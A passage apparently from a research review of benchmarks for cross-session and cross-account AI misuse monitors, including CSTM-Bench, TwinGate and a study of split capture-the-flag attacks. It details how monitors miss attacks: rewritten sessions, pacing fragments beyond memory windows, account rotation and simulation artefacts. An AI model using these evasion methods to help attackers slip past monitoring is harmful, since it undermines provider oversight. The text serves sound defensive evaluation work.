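CSTM-Bench makes a fairer comparison by giving the same model to three monitors that differ in how much history they receive. In its scenarios, agents have a defined job, such as customer support or software deployment, and an attack is an attempt to make the agent break its written rules. Some scenarios involve poisoned documents or colluding agents, so the benchmark is not limited to cases where one customer splits up a task. Azarafrooz wrote a plan for each attack type, and a language model wrote each session without access to the others.

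The benchmark has 26 attack scenarios, 14 ordinary benign ones and 14 hard benign ones. The hard benign scenarios follow the same pattern as an attack but are harmless. In one kind, a long series of harmless approvals ends with a request for one more that the agent is allowed to give. The benchmark reports a separate false-positive rate for each benign class.

In the first version of the benchmark, none of the attacks required a cross-session monitor, because a model that judged each session by itself caught all 26. Azarafrooz then had a stronger model rewrite the sessions that this judge had flagged, while keeping details such as file paths and web addresses that connect one session to another. After the rewriting, 12 of the attacks contained no session that the judge would flag. (The paper's text also gives the number as 14, but its count by scenario supports 12.)

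The full-log monitor reads every message in order. The bounded-memory monitor keeps at most 50 entries, prioritizing the most surprising, and reads only those.

| Monitor | Original attacks caught, of 26 | Rewritten attacks caught, of 26 | Caught among the 12 visible only across sessions | False alarms, ordinary benign, of 14 | False alarms, hard benign, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
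| Full log | 23 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Bounded memory | 25 | 19 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The bounded-memory monitor's six catches in the middle column are inferred from Azarafrooz's lists of the scenarios that each monitor missed. Overall, it caught six more rewritten attacks than the full-log monitor, but five of the six were attacks in which some session still looked suspicious by itself. On the 12 attacks that needed evidence from several sessions, it caught one more. Its main advantage seems to be that harmless messages are less likely to obscure a suspicious one. The full logs fitted easily into the model's context window, so the full-log monitor missed attacks that were entirely in its input.

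The memory limit may not explain the advantage either. The longest attack scenario had 40 messages, which would all have fitted within the limit of 50 entries unless the system stores messages in smaller pieces. The gain could come from ranking and merging the messages, or from the different instructions the model received with the shortened input.

Azarafrooz warns readers to treat every number as directional, because the uncertainty is larger than most of the differences. Catching 6 of 12 attacks gives a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 75%, and catching 5 of 12 gives about 19% to 68%. Zero false alarms in 14 ordinary scenarios is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 20%. The judge, the rewriter and the model behind the monitors were all versions of Claude, and another company's model might react differently to the same rewriting.

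### Timing within one conversation

A good monitor also has to flag an attack in time, and CSTM-Bench can't measure this well. The model gives one verdict on a whole history, and if it reports an attack, the scoring treats every attack message as detected.

Tests within a single conversation measure the timing of alarms more precisely, but they don't test whether a monitor can connect sessions. Many of them use *sequential monitors*, which reassess the conversation after each new message. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested such monitors on split tasks and counted any alarm up to the request labelled harmful in the dataset as a success. Under that rule, an alarm at the first message of an attack scores the same as one just before the harm. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) apply a stricter rule in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They took 582 split tasks and 583 benign counterparts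 from Chen and colleagues' dataset, and used Google's Gemma 4 model to write the agent's replies and make up the tool results.

The *harm window* runs from the agent's first commitment to a harmful action to the tool call that completes the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a deceptive email at message 25 and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first alarm from message 25 through message 68 counts as timely, while one at message 1 is early and one at message 71 is late.

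The results below are for split tasks, with Gemma 4 as the monitor and false alarms in at most 10% of benign conversations. The monitor judges either what the agent is doing (action-framed) or what the tasks accomplish together (intent-framed).

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Attacks flagged at any point | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent message, action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
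| Whole conversation, intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Whole conversation, action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that a model selects from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest AUC has the worst timing. AUC ignores timing, so a monitor can rank attacks correctly for the wrong reason or at the wrong moment. The monitor in the first row was given only the agent's current message and still reached 0.90, so most of these tasks were recognisable without any history. An AUC of 0.95 here is therefore a poor guide to performance on attacks whose parts have each passed a judge.

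Almost all the badly timed alarms were early. Pramod and colleagues regard these as failures because they interrupt an agent that hasn't yet done anything harmful. A provider might disagree, since it would want an alarm at the third cake question if the evidence were sound. When the researchers also accepted alarms up to four messages before the window, the timing scores of five monitors rose by 14 to 27 percentage points. Many of the early alarms were therefore early by no more than four messages.

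Some early alarms were based on little evidence. The researchers inspected 21 of these alarms and found that many concerned preparatory steps, and one came before any harmful content had appeared. They also made copies of the attacks in which the agent refused at the point where it would first have committed to harm. With most models, action-framed monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. A provider may want to know about such users, but these alarms show that the monitors responded partly to what was requested and not just to the agent's behaviour.

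The timing scores are somewhat optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds on the test data. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the scores fell by about 12 percentage points on average. The start of the window is also uncertain. Language models placed it, and two different models chose the same message in 67.5% of 40 conversations.

A harm window could also apply to several sessions, but the result would then depend on how often the monitor combined them. If the window opened on Monday and closed on Thursday, a monitor that combined a user's sessions every Sunday would always be late, even with an AUC of 1.

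## How is an attacker with many accounts simulated in mass traffic?

To simulate an attacker who rotates accounts, researchers run attacks in many separate contexts, mix the records into a much larger stream of benign conversations, and pass the stream through a monitor in order. The monitor has to find the parts of a campaign in all users' traffic, whereas in single-user benchmarks the tester gives it a set of sessions that belong together.

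The 2026 agent study by Brown and colleagues is a useful example because it compares a monitor built for this kind of traffic with a standard monitor that judges each context separately.

### Score, embed, cluster, escalate

Comparing every conversation with every other one would take too much computation for any monitor. A stream of 27,200 conversations, the size of one background in the study, contains about 370 million pairs. Brown and colleagues use a method that takes less computation to form the groups that their language model reads. The monitor first gives each new request a suspicion score, as a standard monitor would. It then compares the request's embedding with the centre of each existing group and assigns the request to the closest groups, so the computation grows with the number of groups rather than the number of pairs. The monitor calls the language model only if the request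 or its group has accumulated enough suspicion. Most requests never reach the language model, and the added delay is negligible for about 99% of traffic.

The language model reads items that each contain a suspicion score, a session ID and a shortened transcript. It is instructed to treat offensive steps that recur in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one. The monitor can therefore work without data on who owns which account, but the pieces of an attack must look at least slightly suspicious. In the spice-cake example, if all six questions scored zero, they might well land in the same group, but nothing would trigger the model to read that group.

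### Fifty attacks in a crowd

The simulated attacker is a supervisor model that divides a job among several workers. Each worker has its own limited context and sees only its part of the job, and the supervisor combines the results. According to Brown and colleagues, a standard monitor catches these attacks only a fifth as often as it catches earlier agent attacks.

The jobs are capture-the-flag exercises, security puzzles in which the solver takes apart a practice system to find hidden text called the flag. In a separate test on ten hard exercises, the open model gpt-oss-120b solved none alone but 37% to 40% when it could delegate to the stronger GPT-5.2. The solve rate fell with the largest number of workers, so splitting a job further can also make the attacker less successful. Another supervisor, GLM-5, solved 90% of the exercises without help. An attacker who had GLM-5 would gain little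 on these tasks by spreading requests over a provider's accounts. Testers who simulated only such attackers would learn little about the misuse that a provider could prevent.

In the main experiment, Brown and colleagues mixed 50 attack tasks with 10 or 100 times as many benign conversations. They repeated the runs with five different samples of benign traffic. Comparing these runs shows how much the results depend on which innocent users are present, but every run uses the same attacks.

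| Background | Monitor | Campaign recall | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times | Cross-account, fewer alarms | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Standard, fewer alarms | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Cross-account, more alarms | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 times | Standard, more alarms | 85.0% | 9.01% |

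The last two rows show the advantage most clearly. At the same recall, the cross-account monitor interrupts less than half as many benign conversations, about 1,170 out of 27,200 instead of 2,450.

In the table, raising the cross-account monitor's recall from 65.8% to 85.0% catches roughly ten more of 50 campaigns but also interrupts about 770 more benign conversations, or around 80 for each additional campaign. A provider might accept that many interruptions to catch serious break-ins, but probably not to catch minor rule violations.

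Brown and colleagues also report that their monitor catches attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor. At the setting where it caught 85.0% of campaigns, its time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3%. These figures describe the slow end of the range, not a typical campaign. The text labels them 99th percentiles, but the paper isn't consistent about which percentile it uses.

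If these figures are 99th percentiles, they may reflect misses more than speed. A missed campaign scores its full length, and the two monitors missed 15% and 32% of campaigns, so the slowest 1% could all be long campaigns that the monitor missed. With only 50 attack tasks, each figure also depends on a few of the worst results. Comparing the median time among detected campaigns, at equal recall, would show more directly whether the cross-account monitor is faster.

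### How the scoring rule affects recall

In this study, one denied request is enough for a campaign to count as caught. Suppose a campaign has six harmful requests and the monitor denies each with a probability of one in six. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one denial is

$$1-\left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^6 \approx 66.5\%$$

That is close to the recall reported for the setting with fewer alarms, yet this imaginary monitor answers five out of six harmful requests.

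The rule also rewards chance. If a monitor flags a share $f$ of conversations completely at random, it will catch a campaign of $n$ conversations with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

A monitor that flags conversations at random would catch 23% of six-conversation campaigns at the false-positive rate of 4.30%, and 43% at 9.01%. It would catch 89% of 50-conversation campaigns even at the lower rate. Recall therefore needs to be compared with a random baseline on campaigns of the same lengths, particularly when a simulation includes large campaigns.

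Despite these limitations, the comparison between the two monitors still has value. Both are scored by the same rule, and the cross-account monitor does better at an equal false-positive rate. The absolute recall is much harder to interpret, because a provider cares whether the attacker completes the task.

### What the crowd is made of

Capture-the-flag exercises are useful for testing because they hurt nobody and the tester can check automatically whether the attack worked. But solving them is a normal part of security training, so the label "harmful" is a convention here. The requests concern a practice system rather than a hospital's network, and the attacker has no stolen data to sell or victim to contact.

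The choice of exercises could also affect false alarms. If thirty students worked on the same exercise, they would produce similar offensive steps in thirty sessions, which the language model is instructed to treat as strong evidence of misuse. The model is also told not to deny a request merely because it mentions such an exercise, and that the policy can block legitimate defensive work. The recorded background activity probably includes few security classes, so a provider popular with security students could see many more false alarms than the experiment suggests.

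Another limitation is that the monitor's advantage narrows as background traffic grows very large, according to the study's abstract. This isn't obvious from the results above. At 10 times background, interpolating between the two ends of the reported range gives an advantage of about nine percentage points at a false-positive rate of 2.72%. At 100 times, the advantage is about eleven points at 1.47%. Because the false-positive rates differ, these results can't confirm or rule out the narrowing, which may refer to other settings. They do show that good recall comes with more false alarms in the larger crowd.

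Detection is likely to get worse at a larger scale because more innocent items will have scores similar to the attacker's. Suppose a group contains five items from an attacker, and the language model reads the ten most suspicious items in the group. If only three innocent items have similar scores, the model reads all five attack items. With ten times as much traffic, there would be 30 such innocent items, and if they and the attack items were ranked randomly, the model would read an average of 1.4 attack items. With a thousand times as much traffic, the average would be 0.02. More specific groups would help, but they might split up the attacker's items.

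Brown and colleagues suggest that a provider should first filter its traffic to keep the background manageable. The test then has to include the filter. If the filter removes 99% of benign conversations, it can reduce the number of benign conversations for every harmful one from 10,000 to 100. But if it also removes every piece of one campaign in five, the monitor can't detect more than 80% of campaigns, however well it clusters the rest. Recall measured only on the filtered stream would leave out the campaigns the filter removed.

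### Traffic with no names at all

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assumes that a provider has no reliable information about who sent a request. Its monitor receives a single stream of text without accounts, IP addresses or session labels, and has to recognise related requests from their content alone.

Ordinary embeddings are poor at this, because two pieces of the same harmful task may have little in common on the surface. Flour and glaze are different subjects even if both belong to the secret cake. The researchers therefore trained one embedding model to place pieces of the same harmful goal close together and keep benign requests away from them. They included the original, undivided goal in the training so that its pieces would cluster around it. They used a second, unmodified embedding model to detect requests that are nearly identical in meaning.

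Let $s_t$ be the ordinary embedding of request $t$ and $z_t$ the specially trained one. TwinGate compares both with those of all earlier requests $j$ in its memory. It blocks the new request as part of an attack if

$$\max_j(s_t \cdot s_j) \leq \tau_{sem}
\quad \text{and} \quad
\max_j(z_t \cdot z_j) > \tau_{int}$$

A larger product means greater similarity, and the two values of $\tau$ are thresholds. The first condition means that nobody has asked nearly the same question before. If somebody has, TwinGate copies its earlier decision, so that a popular harmless question doesn't set off alarms just because many people ask it. The second condition means that the request seems to serve the same harmful goal as some earlier request.

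TwinGate can act quickly because it needs only one earlier match. The first piece of a new campaign usually gets through because there is nothing to match it with. But two strangers can also complete a match. If one baker asks about flour and another about glaze, and the trained embedding connects both questions to the forbidden recipe, TwinGate blocks the second baker. It has no account information, so it can't tell the two bakers from one attacker.

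The dataset is much larger than the one in the agent study, with over 3.62 million requests from 603,842 independent benign questions, 250,625 divided benign tasks and 8,681 divided harmful ones. The harmful goals come from four existing collections of dangerous requests. Three models with their refusal training removed divided both the harmful and the benign tasks. Using the same models for both is sensible, because otherwise a monitor could learn to recognise the writing style of an attack generator.

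The researchers kept a harmful task only if its combined answer got the highest rating for being harmful and usable. They put 80% of the tasks in the training set and 10% each in the validation and test sets, and kept all pieces of a task in the same set. TwinGate was therefore tested on goals that weren't in its training data. It did only slightly worse on attacks from a splitting model that the researchers had left out of training.

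Sun and colleagues define recall as the share of harmful goals for which TwinGate blocks at least one piece, much like the rule in the agent study. TwinGate's recall exceeded 76%, with a false-positive rate below 0.2% on benign requests. At the same recall, a monitor that reads a fixed window of recent requests had a false-positive rate nearly 100 times as high. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the window monitor because it was designed for windows that contain only one user's requests.

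The main test can contain several versions of an attack on the same goal, and pieces of one version could help TwinGate catch another. When the researchers kept only one version of each attack, recall was still 77%, so this overlap doesn't seem to explain the result. In that test, TwinGate first blocked a campaign at request 2.65 on average, after the attacker had received about 1.65 answers. Requiring two earlier matches instead of one lowered recall to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%.

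TwinGate's false-positive rate is per request, while the agent study by Brown and colleagues reports a rate per conversation, so TwinGate's much lower figure is not directly comparable. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.2% per request gives about a 2% chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation of ten requests, which is within the agent study's range.

The benign traffic may also be too easy. The researchers discarded every benign question that Llama Guard classified as unsafe. This helped ensure that the benign labels were correct, but it also removed innocent questions that looked dangerous, which a monitor is most likely to block. None of the benign sources is designed to supply matched benign requests either. In a later study with such requests and unlinkable accounts, Sun and colleagues got much worse results from adapted versions of both monitors.

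TwinGate's evaluation includes an automated attacker that divides tasks and responds to the monitor. This attacker succeeded about 99% of the time without TwinGate and 9% with it. Success rose to at most 18% when the attacker tried to evade detection, even with access to the trained model. On recorded campaigns, TwinGate's recall was 76%, so it missed almost a quarter of them. Sun and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a live attacker makes failed attempts, which TwinGate stores and can match with later requests. An attacker who made no failed attempts would leave less evidence, so the recorded campaigns may be the harder test in this respect.

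### Pacing

Both monitors depend on remembering earlier requests. Suppose an attacker sends one fragment every 6 days and a monitor keeps requests for 30 days. The number of fragments it can see at once is at most

$$\frac{30}{6} = 5$$

A campaign of 10 fragments lasts 54 days and one of 40 lasts 234 days, but the monitor never has more than five fragments in view at once.

The monitor's alarm rule determines whether this defeats it. A rule that requires three related fragments would trigger an alarm on day 12 in either campaign. A rule that requires half of a task's components would trigger one on day 24 for a ten-component task, but never for a twelve-component task. The monitor would have to store requests for more than 234 days to have all 40 fragments at once.

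The example assumes perfectly regular timing. If the fragments instead arrive at random, still averaging one every six days, a given 30-day period has about a 38% chance of containing six or more. A twelve-component task would then have a good chance of setting off the alarm at some point. A simulation that varies only the average interval could miss this, so it should also include irregular campaigns.

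Pacing also slows the attacker down. Someone who needs six answers can wait a month, but the companies that distilled Claude's answers collected hundreds of thousands or millions of them, and couldn't have done so at one every six days. A test should therefore base the pace on the size of the task and any deadline the attacker faces.

There are few experiments on pacing. In the closest 2026 test, part of the TwinGate study, Sun and colleagues spaced the pieces of each attack as far apart as possible in benign traffic and limited how many requests TwinGate could store. When its memory was full, TwinGate merged similar requests and dropped those that had gone longest without a match. Performance, measured as AUC relative to unlimited memory, held up when the memory could store 25% as many entries as there were requests in the stream. It fell noticeably at 15% and badly at 10%. That measure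 doesn't show how much recall remained at a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

The time covered by a quarter of the traffic depends on how busy the service is. One of the graphics processors in the study can hold about 6 million requests, which is 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests per second, the rate in the researchers' storage test. If those 6 million entries are a quarter of the stream, the whole stream lasts less than seven hours. Thirty days at the same rate would produce about 2.6 billion requests. Larger databases can store more, and merging works better when many requests are similar, but the experiment provides no direct evidence about attackers who wait for days.

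Azarafrooz's CSTM-Bench, the benchmark of 26 attack types, arranges messages in five patterns, including sudden bursts, an even spread, and a flood of harmless activity before the attack. Each attack type always has the same pattern, so if a monitor misses the burst attacks, the cause could be the timing or the kind of attack. The benchmark also measures detection by a message's position in the sequence rather than by time.

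The later work on unlinkable identities includes timing and the age of a group of requests in its theory, but Sun and colleagues don't vary either in the attacks they test. No published 2026 test seems to take the same campaigns, change the interval between requests from hours to days or weeks, and report recall for different memory lengths. This experiment would be easy to run with recorded attacks, because researchers would only have to change the timestamps and replay the stream.

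### Describing the simulated attackers

A recall figure applies only to the mix of attackers in the test. If a monitor catches 95% of careless attackers and 15% of careful ones, its overall recall is 79% when four in five attackers are careless. The same monitor's recall is 31% when four in five are careful. Since nobody knows the real proportions, testers should state the proportions they simulate and report results separately for each type of attacker.

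Eight variables seem particularly important. The last two columns describe the main experiments and, where stated, the additional tests in the two studies.

| Variable | Why it matters | Agent study | TwinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | More accounts leave less evidence on each | Set by how the supervisor divides the task | No account information |
| Account age | An old account may have a long innocent history | Not varied | No account information |
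| Cost of replacement | It limits how many bans an attacker can absorb | Not varied | Treated as free |
| Requests per account | A high volume can reveal an account by itself | Not varied separately | Effectively one |
| Timing | Evidence may expire before the next request | Not varied | Spacing varied relative to memory |
| Skill | A better attacker needs fewer attempts and less help | Two supervisors, in tests of solving only | Three splitting models and attackers with different knowledge |
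| Reuse of material | Repeated text or files make pieces easier to connect | Not varied in the main test | Near-duplicates removed; one attacker rewrites requests |
| Reaction to bans | An attacker may stop, retry or change accounts | Not varied in the main test | Retries after a block, but no account bans |

The agent study mainly varies the size of the crowd, which is part of the background traffic rather than the attacker's behaviour. Its two-month red-team exercise covers some of the missing behaviour but doesn't compare one variable at a time under controlled conditions. TwinGate varies more of the attacker's behaviour, but it assumes complete anonymity, which removes four account variables from the experiment. That assumption makes sense as a worst case, though it could lead a provider to overlook the value of evidence it has, such as a payment card shared by twenty accounts.

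The cost of replacing banned accounts is easy to leave out because it doesn't directly affect recall. Suppose an attacker needs 600 answers and each account is banned after 20 requests, so the attack takes 30 accounts. A better monitor that bans accounts after 10 requests raises that to 60. The attacker still gets all 600 answers, so a score based on completed attacks shows no improvement. But if each account costs $100, the better monitor adds $3,000 to the cost of the attack. At $1 per account, it adds only $30, too little to matter to most attackers.

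For this reason, Sun and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims that a cross-session monitor works report what happens after a block and what a new identity costs. They also recommend stating the unit by which the monitor groups evidence, such as an account or a set of similar requests, and why this unit should correspond to one attacker.

Testing every combination would be impractical, since three values for each of the eight variables would give 6,561 populations. An evaluator could start with one baseline population and change one variable at a time, but would still need to test combinations that are likely to reinforce each other, such as account rotation and pacing. If the person in the cake example sends one question every six days and rotates through three accounts, each account sends a question only every 18 days. An account monitor with a 30-day memory would then have at most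 two questions to examine at once. Pacing alone, with six questions on one account, would leave up to five visible, while rotation alone, with six questions sent quickly from three accounts, could leave three on one account if the attacker divided them unevenly.

A simulation can take its starting values from reported cases. In Anthropic's September disclosures, for example, Zhipu ran heavy traffic through a few hundred accounts, while Moonshot spread light traffic over thousands. The simulation could include both patterns and vary them in either direction. Neither of the two studies tests a single campaign near Moonshot's scale, so their recall figures don't apply to an attacker with thousands of accounts.

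## Do simulated attackers behave like real ones?

Every simulation depends on guesses about how attackers and innocent users behave. Researchers have had little chance to check these guesses for campaigns that misuse AI models. But they eventually compared simulations with real data in two older fields, the detection of network break-ins and of fake social media accounts. They found that the network simulation had unrealistic innocent traffic and the fake-account simulations had unrealistic attackers.

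### The imitation air force base

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran large public tests of intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a computer network for signs of attack, with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* (Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, 2000) explains why the laboratory simulated its traffic. Recording and attacking a working network would have exposed private messages and might have damaged the network. Removing the private material from a recording was too difficult, and adding attacks to a recording could have left telltale traces.

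The laboratory built a private network that imitated a small air force base. Programs simulated secretaries, programmers and managers sending email, browsing websites and logging in to other computers. The researchers made some of the emails match the word-pair frequencies of about 10,000 real messages.

McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), objected that the laboratory had published no evidence that detectors would raise similar false alarms on real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of malformed data that looks suspicious, and the imitation base seemed to have very little traffic for its supposed size. The 1998 data also contained fewer probes, which scan a network for weaknesses, than attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine (64 compared with 114), although probes were by far the most commonly reported attacks at the time. McHugh didn't show that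 any of this had changed the results, but he argued that the experimenters were responsible for ruling it out.

*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) describes a detector that "could not possibly work". It examined a single byte of each packet that opened a connection. In the best version, this was the third of the four bytes in the sender's internet address. The detector recorded which values occurred in attack-free training data and later raised an alarm whenever a new one appeared. It found 79 of 177 attacks in the 1999 data, or 45%, with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the official evaluation had found 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with up to 100 false alarms allowed. When Mahoney and Chan mixed in real traffic from a university server, the detector found no attacks.

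The detector had worked because the imitation base had so few visitors. The training data contained only 29 outside addresses, so a new address was a good sign of an attack. New addresses are normal on a public web server. The university server received connections from 24,924 addresses, and more than half of them appeared only in the second half of the recording.

Another giveaway was a counter that goes down by one each time a packet passes through a router. In many attack packets it was one lower than in normal traffic, probably because the laboratory had generated the two on different machines. Mahoney and Chan thought that most of the attacks were realistic, but that the normal traffic around them made them easy to find.

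### Fake accounts that didn't cluster

A simulation can also share a mistaken assumption with the detector it tests. By 2011, researchers had developed several programs, such as SybilGuard and SumUp, to find fake accounts on social networks. The programs assumed that an attacker could create any number of fake accounts and make them friends with each other, but that real people would turn down most requests from strangers. The fake accounts would then form a dense cluster with few links to the rest of the network, and the programs looked for such clusters. To test the programs, researchers inserted clusters of fake accounts into real friendship networks. The tests showed that the programs could find these clusters, but did not show whether real attackers' accounts formed them.

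*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) examined about 660,000 fake accounts that Renren, then China's largest social network, had caught. About 80% of them had no link to any other fake account in the data. The rest formed 7,094 groups. The largest group had 63,541 accounts, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9.8 million links to ordinary users, or about 73 outward links for every internal one. The detection programs needed fake accounts to form groups with more internal than outward links, and the study found no such group.

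Fake accounts befriended real people more easily than the programs assumed. In a sample of 1,000 fake accounts, users accepted an average of 26% of their friend requests, compared with 79% for normal accounts. But the fake accounts sent so many requests that they still made many friends. Attackers also rarely linked their fake accounts to each other on purpose. Their software searched for popular users to befriend, and it sometimes picked other fake accounts that had become popular.

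Like other studies of detected cases, this one omits attackers who weren't caught. It may also underestimate how many attackers built tight clusters, because about 100,000 of the accounts came from a detector Yang and colleagues had built to look for accounts whose friends didn't know each other. That detector was less likely to flag a fake account in a tight cluster. Still, the study shows that a great many attackers didn't build clusters, so a test in which every attacker does is unrealistic.

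Cross-account monitors for AI misuse that group requests by similarity rely on a similar assumption, that the pieces of a campaign resemble each other. If one language model writes all the pieces in a simulation, they may resemble each other more than a real attacker's requests would, and the test would then be too easy for these monitors.

### A giveaway in the benign requests

The Johns Hopkins study of accounts that a provider can't link, published in August 2026, contains a simulation artefact. Sun and colleagues needed matched benign requests, so they had language models write versions of each attack request for innocent settings. All 11,393 benign requests in their main dataset began with the same 162 characters, and none of the original attack requests did.

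The researchers tested eight methods of scoring requests, and five of them separated the attack requests from the benign ones almost perfectly. They then deleted the shared opening, the background text after it, and a closing instruction, and scored the requests again. The AUC of all five methods fell to about 0.5, the level of chance.

| What the score is based on | AUC with the shared text | AUC without it |
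|---|---|---|
| Patterns of words and characters | 0.9999 | 0.49 |
| Similarity to known pieces of attacks | 0.9999 | 0.51 |
| Clusters of requests, read by a judge model | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| A running summary, read by a judge model | 0.991 | 0.53 |
| Earlier requests and task descriptions, read by a judge model | 0.972 | 0.52 |

The judge models received only the first 400 characters of each request. The benign requests usually opened with much more background text than that, so the judges received the actual question in only three of the 2,491 benign requests in this test. A developer who saw only the middle column might have concluded that these monitors could detect an attacker's intentions.

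An artefact can also make a monitor look worse. Sun and colleagues adapted TwinGate, the monitor for anonymous traffic, and their first version read only the first 64 tokens (words or parts of words) of each request. In the benign requests, a shared opening filled 33 of those tokens. TwinGate's specially trained embedding could not distinguish requests for pieces of an attack from unrelated traffic (AUC 0.47). After they removed the shared text, let the model read more of each request and made its search exact, the AUC rose to 0.78.

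In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues kept the shared opening from revealing the attacker. They pooled each attack request with its benign versions and rotated which text served as the attack, so that each had this role about equally often over 64 rounds. The monitor based on word patterns then blocked attack requests only 1.04 times as often as benign ones. Other evaluators could use the same rotation, provided that every text in the pool obtains the same capability. Sun and colleagues checked this by running the code that each request produced.

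### How to check a simulation

An evaluator can look for artifacts of the simulation by training a classifier to distinguish simulated benign activity from real benign activity. If its AUC on new examples is close to 0.5, the classifier performs about as well as chance, although a better one might detect a difference. If the AUC is high, the evaluator should find out which features the classifier relied on.

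A second classifier could try to distinguish attacks from matched benign requests using only details that shouldn't matter, such as length, formatting or the first hundred characters. In the Johns Hopkins data, every benign test request had the same first hundred characters, while the 81 attack requests had 63 different openings, so even a very simple classifier would have detected this difference.

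Some differences between simulated and real data are harmless. One field in the network packets took 4 values in the simulated traffic and 44 in the real traffic, but Mahoney and Chan found that it didn't help to identify any of the attacks. To see whether a difference matters, an evaluator can remove it and run the test again. Mahoney and Chan did this by adding real traffic, but all of it came from one server, so it couldn't correct unrealistic patterns of which machines received connections. The real traffic also contained at least 33 suspicious web requests, and an AI provider's real customer activity would include some from attackers too.

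Giveaways can also come from the model that wrote the requests. Sun and colleagues compared benign requests written by the attacker's model with benign requests written by a commercial model. The monitor based on word patterns rated the text from the attacker's model as less suspicious in about 73% of pairs. An evaluator should therefore have each model write both malicious and benign requests, as in the TwinGate dataset, and keep all the output of at least one model out of the training data.

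Testers should also keep whole families of attacks out of the training data. In the 1998 evaluation, at about ten false alarms a day, the best systems detected 63% to 93% of the types of attack they had seen in training, depending on the category. They missed roughly half of the new attacks in two categories, break-ins by outsiders and attempts to disable a service. This weakness would have been much harder to see if the laboratory had split its attacks randomly between training and testing.

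An attack with a new name may leave much the same traces as an old one. The new probes in 1998 resembled the old ones, and the best systems detected about 90% or more of all probes. McHugh criticised the laboratory for grouping attacks by the attacker's goal, because attacks with the same goal can leave completely different traces. Grouping them by those traces would make more sense. For split tasks, this could mean keeping together all campaigns that a model divided in the same way, even if their goals differ.

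New task families can affect a monitor's false alarm rate as well as its recall. One monitor that Sun and colleagues tested blocked 0.6% of matched benign requests in familiar task families, but 65% in eleven new ones.

People who didn't build the monitor should write the attacks, because its developers will tend to think of the attacks they designed it to catch. The 1998 evaluation did this well. Lincoln Laboratory prepared the attacks, six other groups supplied the detectors, and those six groups didn't know which connections in the test data were attacks. But independent attack writers can miss attacks too. Lippmann and colleagues acknowledge that they included no very slow scans that used several addresses to check only one or two entry points. Scanning slowly from several addresses is the network equivalent of pacing misuse and rotating accounts.

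Using real attack tools also helps, where this is safe. Most of the attacks in the 1999 data ran published attack code. One exception was smurf, a flood of traffic that the laboratory simulated without such code. The simulation contained errors that a real smurf attack wouldn't, and a detector could use them to recognise it.

Evaluators can record a simulation's assumptions and compare them with campaigns detected later. In the four distillation campaigns in Anthropic's September 2026 report, average activity ranged from about 6 to 860 requests or exchanges per account per day. A simulation that covered only 50 to 500 would have excluded three of the four. Such a mismatch shows that the simulation is too narrow, but a match is weaker evidence that it is broad enough, because evaluators can compare it only with campaigns that were detected.

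Finally, the evaluator should vary the assumptions and report whether the ranking of the monitors changes. McHugh quotes Stephen Moshier, an early researcher on software that finds words in recorded speech. Moshier found that comparisons between techniques changed with the test recordings and became stable only after he greatly enlarged the collection.

Suppose monitor A catches 90% of conspicuous campaigns and 20% of quiet ones, while monitor B catches 70% and 40%. If $p$ is the share of campaigns that are conspicuous, A has higher recall when

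$$0.9p + 0.2(1-p) > 0.7p + 0.4(1-p)$$

which is true when $p$ is greater than one half. A provider doesn't know $p$, but it may have reason to believe that most campaigns are quiet, and that would be enough to choose B. Reporting the point at which the ranking changes is therefore more useful than reporting one average for an arbitrary mix.

### What an unrealistic simulation can still show

Simulations are still useful despite this history, because even an unrealistic test can expose a real failure. One of the new attacks in 1998 sent about 10,000 identical emails to one person within a few seconds, and almost all the systems missed it. More realistic traffic would hardly have made the attack easier to notice. Similarly, if an account monitor misses six plainly worded questions about the secret cake from one account with hardly any other activity, its developers have something to fix. They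 should first check that the test isn't at fault, as it partly was when TwinGate could read only the beginning of each request.

Researchers can also use a simulation to compare two monitors under stated conditions. Even McHugh accepted that the Lincoln Laboratory evaluation allowed "a rough comparison" of existing systems. But such a comparison can mislead if an artefact helps one monitor much more than the other. The table below shows Mahoney and Chan's results for three detectors, with and without real traffic. LERAD learns rules about normal connections, and SPADE looks for connections to unusual destinations.

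| Detector | False alarms | Attacks found, simulated traffic only | Attacks found, real traffic added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte of the sender's address | 43 without real traffic, 0 with it | 79 | 0 |
| LERAD | 100 | 80–91 | 29–30 |
| SPADE, default setting | 200 | 8 | 7–9 |

On simulated traffic alone, the one-byte detector found about ten times as many attacks as SPADE. With real traffic added, the one-byte detector found none and SPADE found at least seven, so the artefact had reversed their ranking. LERAD did better than SPADE in both tests, even though SPADE was allowed more false alarms, which makes the ranking of those two more trustworthy.

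LERAD still lost about two-thirds of its detections, and not all of the lost detections had been due to artefacts. Mahoney and Chan examined one run of each test and judged whether each detection had a plausible basis. The number that did fell from 49 to 25 when real traffic was added. The real traffic had removed false clues, but it had also made some genuine ones harder to use.

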